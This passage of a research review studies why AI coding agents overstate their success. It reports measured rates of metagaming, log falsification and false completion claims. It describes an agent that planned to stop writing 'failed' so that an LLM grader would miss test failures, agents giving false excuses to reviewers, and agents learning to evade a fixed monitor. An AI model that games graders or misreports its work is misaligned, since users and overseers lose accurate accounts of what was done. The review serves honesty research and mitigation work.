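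One of their tests closely resembles ordinary false reporting of work. The researchers give an agent an impossible coding task and check whether it submits a change and falsely claims to have completed the task. In one attempt, a late checkpoint's reasoning raised the possibility that hidden tests would catch its workaround. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of that checkpoint's attempts and in 58.3% of attempts by the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so later training barely reduced it.

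Reasoning about graders doesn't reliably lead to misconduct, however. In a test where the agent could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, such reasoning increased during training, but misconduct ended about where it had started. On log falsification, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts and the released o3 in 0.7%, so an unreleased checkpoint is a poor guide to how often the finished product falsifies logs. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9% in the checkpoint to 2.7% in o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders.

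Safety training may not fix the problem permanently. The discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that further capabilities training increased reasoning about reward even in models that had already received safety training, though the researchers had not studied this in depth.

Explicit metagaming seems to be very rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These are minimum figures, because they cover only reasoning that the model wrote down and that the researchers flagged and checked. Overselling is much more common. Transluce found it in about a third of SWE-chat sessions, mostly with Claude models. If those models are at all similar to OpenAI's, explicit thoughts about graders can accompany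 only a tiny share of over-reporting. In the rest, the models must either think about graders without writing it down or not think about them at all.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for unwritten thoughts of this kind in tens of thousands of training sessions. A tool translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each session into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of sessions, they did even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all sessions, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

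Early versions of Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote such thoughts down. One task was to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user what to do. Anthropic found no clear instances of this kind of reasoning in the final model.

A better example of an agent shaping its account of the work for a grader comes from Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 4.8. The harness used a language model as a grader to keep the agent from finishing too early. The grader read only the latest part of the transcript, and it kept sending the agent back because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the grader was wrong. It then planned to stop writing "failed" in its commands and commentary, and to produce enough clean output that the grader would no longer see the earlier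 failures. The grader was a program, so a wish to please a person is unlikely to explain the plan. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

Yet Opus 4.8 also did better than earlier Claude models on a test of honest work summaries. In this test, the model receives the record of a flawed coding session and a request to summarize the work, sometimes with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. (The card also calls this a fivefold fall, which doesn't match those figures.)

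A model can think more about graders and still write more honest summaries, because it has a good reason to be accurate if it expects a grader to check its summary. The test may also be a poor guide to long jobs, since the sessions are fairly short and the model didn't do the work it is summarizing. A Digital Applied (2026) blog post about a later card gives a rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 on the same test. In OverclaimBench, where the agents summarized their own long reviews, Fable 5 misled the user in most of its incomplete runs. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the models judging Anthropic's evaluations come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions.

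Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use. Steering the model away from grader awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks and, according to Højmark and colleagues, lowered its reward in training. So at least part of what this model writes while coding seems to depend on an internal representation of the grader. The change in communication might only affect tone or length, but it is more relevant to work reports than a preference for single quotation marks is.

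### What this leaves of the approval view

During o3's capabilities training, the grader's influence on the model's code grew relative to users' influence. This is evidence against the simplest version of the approval view, that an agent reports good news because it has learned to please the person reading the report.

The approval view doesn't need that version, though. In RLHF, the grader's scores reflect raters' choices, so if raters prefer good news, a model that tracks only its grader will still learn to give it. The model would be seeking reward, but human preferences would explain why good news is rewarded.

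Højmark and colleagues were also likely to find this shift in the training they studied, because it aimed at capabilities. Their paper has no equivalent measurement for an RLHF run, which might have increased the influence of users instead. They point out that the same model could rely on habits of satisfying the user in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training. It could therefore flatter users in conversation and still track graders when it writes code.

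The experiment's documents also described users in the abstract, as a worldwide community of developers with a shared taste in code, rather than as one person waiting to hear whether a bug is fixed. An agent might disregard the community's taste and still be highly responsive to the person in the conversation.

A more direct test would teach an agent that graders and users want different kinds of reports. One copy of the agent could learn that graders reward confident summaries while users want to hear about every failure, and the other copy could learn the reverse. Both would then get jobs that they can't finish. The existing documents are public, according to *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong post about the paper, so other researchers could use them as a template.

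### Habits that need no grader

An agent could also over-report without tracking anyone's approval. If its rewarded sessions usually ended with a confident summary, it can learn to end sessions that way out of habit, with no belief about who is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues draw the same distinction for cheating, where a model could learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed trick without any general tendency to satisfy graders. Greenblatt's apparent-success-seeking can also occur without the agent tracking approval.

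An agent that falsely reports success out of habit can write exactly the same words as one that seeks reward. But a reward-seeking agent should start admitting failures after it learns that its grader rewards such admissions, while an agent with a fixed habit should keep writing "done". Habit would produce a log-odds gap near zero, but so would documents that failed to change the agent's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

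One experiment on Opus 4.8 suggests that habit doesn't fully explain the overreporting. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model more often deceived people unprompted and left out important information. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning, then ignored or omitted it in its final answer.

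The suppression also made the model's output worse in general, and suppressing unrelated representations had a smaller effect in the same direction, so part of the increase may come from general damage. If the rest is a real effect, Opus 4.8 is somewhat more forthcoming when it detects a test, and honesty tests will overstate how honest its ordinary reports are. A fixed habit would produce the same reports whether or not the model detected a test.

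## Whether changing what is rewarded changes the reports

If rewards taught agents to overstate their success, training with different rewards should make their reports more accurate. OpenAI has tried this on a commercial model, and other researchers have tried related changes on smaller ones. Deception usually became less common, but it is much harder to show that the change in reward caused this, or that the improvement extends to ordinary work reports.

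### Rewarding an agent for admitting failure

OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To correct this in o3's successor, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

The tasks came from settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some were coding jobs with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or far too much work. Others required a tool, such as web browsing, that the developers had disabled or set to return errors. In the rest, the developers had removed something the request depended on, such as the image the user was asking about.

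Reports on impossible tasks are easy to grade because the developers know in advance that the agent can't finish. Any claim to have finished must be false, so the grader doesn't need to examine the work. The developers also reward admissions of failure only on these tasks, so the reward gives the agent little reason to give up on ordinary ones, as long as it can tell the two kinds apart.

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
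|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable questions | Questions it declined to answer (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |
| Conversations representative of real use | Responses that a monitor flagged as deceptive | 4.8% | 2.1% |

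The improvement was smaller on tests that were less like the training tasks. Deception fell by 64%, 82% and 90% on the first three tests, which closely resemble those tasks, and by 56% in the representative conversations. On AbstentionBench, the share of unanswerable questions that the model tried to answer fell from 56% to 47%, or by about a sixth.

The monitor in the last row reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. It would miss more if GPT-5 had learned to deceive without showing it in its reasoning. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI later found that GPT-5's reasoning was, on average, easier to monitor than o3's.

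### What else changed between o3 and GPT-5

These figures compare two finished products that differed in many ways besides the reward for admissions. OpenAI also scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward, so a supporter of the approval view could credit that change instead. The company also trained the model to make fewer factual errors, and gpt-5-thinking's error rate on typical ChatGPT questions was 65% lower than o3's. Deception in the coding test fell by almost exactly the same proportion, so a supporter of the honest-mistake view could argue that the new model was simply better at noticing what had gone wrong.

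The choice of tests also favours GPT-5. OpenAI chose settings where its earlier models had done badly, and a new model will tend to look better than its predecessor in such settings even without special training. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on a test where o3 had done well. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes this test, which involved falsified readings and on which o3 was almost always honest. GPT-5 was deceptive in 3% of runs when its instructions gave it a weakly worded goal and in 21% when the goal was strongly worded. With the strong wording, it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its default policy of honesty. Across all of Apollo Research's tests, however, o3 was more deceptive than GPT-5.

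To isolate the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, reward only one for admissions, and compare their reports on tasks unlike those in training.

### Newer models on longer jobs

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it introduced this training. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, those models misled the user in 205 of 219 incomplete runs (93.6%) and admitted the gap in the other 14. If the training had taught the models a general habit of admitting when they fall short, they should have done so much more often.

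This doesn't prove that the training failed. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 or GPT-5, so 93.6% could be an improvement on a higher rate. Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-5.6's training still included impossible tasks. OpenAI did keep measuring the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reran the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

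If the training did carry over, it may have taught too narrow a lesson. Something outside the agent's control blocked the impossible tasks, whereas nothing stopped the agents in the file reviews from opening the remaining files. An agent can learn to report that it was unable to do a task without learning to report that it left a feasible one unfinished. The shrinking improvements in OpenAI's own tests fit this explanation. If it is correct, GPT-5.6 should still report a broken tool honestly, and adding long, feasible jobs to the honesty training should help.

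Another possibility is that the main incentive never changed. The grader has the right answer to an impossible task, but for a long review it has to check whether the agent read everything. If graders rarely do that, a claim of complete coverage still earns full marks, however honest the agent is about broken tools. More honesty training might then help only for a while, because each further round of badly graded work would reward false claims of complete coverage. Højmark and colleagues' finding that the grader's influence grew during o3's capabilities training makes this plausible.

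An agent may also misreport its coverage because it has lost track of what it read, and it would then do so even if accuracy earned more reward. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a list of the files it hasn't opened just before it writes its report. If it then admits the gap, it had probably lost track. For the file reviews, though, this is the least convincing of these explanations, because even agents that had read very little often claimed a complete review.

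In incomplete runs, the GPT-5.6 models made an explicit false claim 48% of the time and did not mention what was incomplete 45% of the time, compared with 65% and 8% for the three Claude models. Training that punished false statements without rewarding disclosure could produce this difference, but the two companies' models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that. OpenAI also describes rewarding admissions, which should have discouraged omissions too.

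### A separate reward for honesty

An agent normally uses its closing message both to get credit for its work and to tell the user how the work went. These aims conflict when the work has failed. The confessions method, which OpenAI published in December 2025, puts the honest account in a second output. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

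Rewarding an agent directly for admitting failure may lead it to stop trying. Rewarding the answer and the confession separately avoids this problem. Suppose the answer earns M and an honest confession earns h, whether it reports success or failure. An agent that confesses honestly gets M + h in either case, so it loses no reward by admitting a failure and gains none by failing on purpose.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, and some of the counts were wrong. The letter's first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

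OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all runs. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error that the model hadn't noticed, which a reward for honesty would not have fixed directly.

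In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that exploited the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that fools the judge.

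The model therefore gave two different accounts of the same work, and the accounts diverged as training rewarded them differently. This is good evidence that rewards shape what a model reports. The instructions in the confession request probably also help the model notice its failures, but they didn't change during training, so they can't explain why the confessions improved.

Confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and they leave the message that the user normally reads uncorrected. A developer benefits only if the harness asks for a confession and shows it to them. The experiments were also small. If developers began to penalise answers for what the confessions revealed, admitting a failure would again lower the model's reward.

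### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training signal but changes the instructions that accompany it. If the training examples contain code that passes only the visible tests, developers tell the model during training to write that kind of code. They drop the instruction when people use the model, hoping it has learned to cheat only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings: gaming coding tests, relying on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers in maths, and writing toxic replies. In the coding setting, every training solution was a cheat. With two of the four instructions tested, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before, apparently because it learned to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the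 cheating. The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths setting, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective.

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training doesn't have to change the model's general behaviour as much. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in capitalized Spanish, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

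Tan and colleagues also applied inoculation to models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. This mostly removed the broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code. Inoculation might therefore prevent false work reports if they are a side effect of learning to cheat, but they might remain if training rewards them directly. Tan and colleagues note that their instruction described malice in general, so one that named the specific behaviour might have worked better.

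None of these experiments measured false work reports, and both papers used fine-tuning on examples rather than reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties during reinforcement learning, using a small model that could overwrite its tests or earn reward through sycophancy. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained where they could not cheat in these ways. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a forum post, estimates that inoculation reduces the broader harm from reward hacking by roughly 75–90%. It proposes that the model instead report that a task can be gamed, which is much closer to an honest work report.

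Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research essay that inoculation prompting and similar techniques have not overcome the overselling he sees in practice. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on sessions that earned reward despite a false report, with only one copy instructed during training to claim success whatever happened. If that copy reported honestly once the instruction was removed, while the other kept overclaiming, the result would support the idea that false reporting spreads from badly graded tasks to ordinary ones.

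### Checklists, exit conditions and reviewers

People who use a finished model can't change its rewards, but they can change its instructions and harness. Greenblatt started by telling Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the agent often ignored this. He then required the agent to complete a checklist before finishing, which included checking its work against the original instructions. This helped somewhat, but the agent would fix a few problems and skip the rest of the checklist, so he had to make it start again from the top each time.

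It helped further to make the agent call in a reviewer, a second agent that checked whether the first had followed the instructions. When the reviewer found missing work, the agent sometimes claimed to be short of time, although there was no time limit. It also wrote problems down as limitations or future work instead of fixing them, and a budget gave it another excuse to stop.

Greenblatt also used a stop hook, a check that the harness runs when the agent tries to finish. To finish, the agent had to write a set sentence, something like a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. It sometimes wrote the sentence when the claim was clearly untrue.

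The one-line status that Sethi and colleagues required worked much better. Their tasks were far simpler, but another important difference is that their line could read "FAILED", while Greenblatt's agent could exit only by declaring success. That exit condition rewarded a false claim much as a grader does when it gives no credit for admitting failure. An exit that also accepted a list of unfinished parts might produce more honest reports, though probably more unfinished work as well.

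The agent responded much more to a human user's hint that something needed doing than to an AI reviewer pointing it out. That fits the approval view better than the idea that agents try only to satisfy graders. But training may also have taught the agent that AI reviewers tend to accept excuses.

Greenblatt eventually added a planning agent that split the work into smaller tasks, checked each result and assigned anything missing to a new worker. The full setup mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and the agents' write-ups still partly fooled the reviewers. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Greenblatt had repeatedly told the agents what he wanted, so their persistence suggests that they weren't just misunderstanding him.

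### Checking each claim against the transcript

Greenblatt's reviewers judged whole projects, while FaithDetector, a tool that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, judges individual claims. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the earlier record of the session, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its checks are based on the types of error that the researchers had found in disputed reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code.

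In their comparison with a simple request to the same model, the headline measure is macro-F1, which is built from precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases found. For each class of claim,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average for the two classes.

| Method | F1 on unfaithful claims | F1 on faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
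|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Simple request | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

Both headline scores overstate performance on false claims, because most claims are faithful and those are easier to classify. Even so, FaithDetector missed fewer false claims than the simple request did, and a smaller share of its flags were wrong (9%, compared with 21%).

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from too strict a standard of proof. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a lock file, which records their exact versions. The command normally creates this file, and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards.

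A larger limitation is that the tool checks only the claims a report makes, so it may have nothing to flag when a report leaves out the failed part of a job. Nearly half of the GPT-5.6 models' misleading reviews were omissions. Yang and colleagues also haven't tested whether the tool's warnings change what developers accept or what agents write.

### Putting the transcript into the reward

A developer could turn such a detector into a grader. After each training session, tests would score the code, and the detector would score the report by comparing it with the transcript. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the two scores separate. As with confessions, the developer could apply the reporting score only to the closing message, so an honest account of failed work would still earn a full reporting score.

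The agent might learn to write less instead of writing more accurately. FaithDetector wrongly flags 2.24% of faithful claims. If these errors are independent, the chance that an entirely accurate report has at least one claim wrongly flagged is 4% for a report with two claims, 13% with six and 24% with twelve. A grader that penalized every flagged report would therefore favour short reports, and the agent would run the least risk of a penalty by not mentioning a failure.

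To prevent this, the grader has to reward useful detail and the disclosure of gaps. For the agent that claimed to have added seven tooltips when one was missing, a good correction would say that it added six and name the missing one. Deleting the whole sentence would also remove the false claim, but the user would learn less. Rewarding disclosure is harder than punishing false claims, because the grader must know what the agent left undone.

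Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a transcript-checking reward on three small models. In one setting, the agent played a professional with a hidden mistake or an improper goal, and a user asked about it. In another, it answered questions and could use a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The researchers counted how often it used the tool and presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search.

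Their monitor reads the full transcript, quotes the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it, and explains the connection. A second model, the verifier, checks the accusation. The agent's reward is

task reward − λ × V

where V is the verifier's score for the accusation, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the task reward is at most 1, any λ above 1 makes a fully verified deception cost more than the task can earn. The monitor also trains alongside the agent and earns reward for accusations that hold up.

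| Measure and model | Before training | Task reward only | With a fixed monitor | With a monitor that also learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play, Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Deception in role-play, Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 9.4% |
| Deception in role-play, Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 80.1% | 7.2% |
| Hidden tool use, Gemma-3-4B | 0.1% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
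| Hidden tool use, Qwen3-4B | 0.1% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden tool use, Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The tool results support the grader view. The three models almost never hid their use of the tool before training, and all of them hid it more often after training that rewarded only the outcome. In the role-plays, however, the models were already very deceptive before this training, and the task reward made only one of them worse. The learning monitor still reduced their deception to below 10%, so a penalty can evidently suppress a behaviour that the task reward didn't create. A remedy that works therefore doesn't show what caused the behaviour, and this applies to OpenAI's impossible tasks too.

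A fixed monitor was much less reliable, because agents sometimes learned to get past it. False accusations also undermined the training. When Li and colleagues stopped checking that the monitor's quotations were real, the verifier accepted about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool in 99.86% of tasks, presumably because avoiding it no longer protected the agent from the penalty. With the full method, agents answered more questions correctly without the tool than they had before training, so becoming more honest didn't make them worse at legitimate work. But the models were small and the tasks were short, and none involved summarizing a long coding session.

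Other changes to training have had weaker effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an agent that deceived in 51% of cases when given an incentive. Fine-tuning towards honesty reduced this to 40%, and none of the other changes had a statistically clear effect. Rewarding business success over honesty didn't clearly increase deception, contrary to what a simple version of the grader view would predict, although the training was limited in scale. One form of fine-tuning also made lies more effective. In a control condition, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76% after training towards honesty and to 77% after training towards business success. The researchers attribute the rise to training on dialogues graded for deception, whichever direction the reward favoured.
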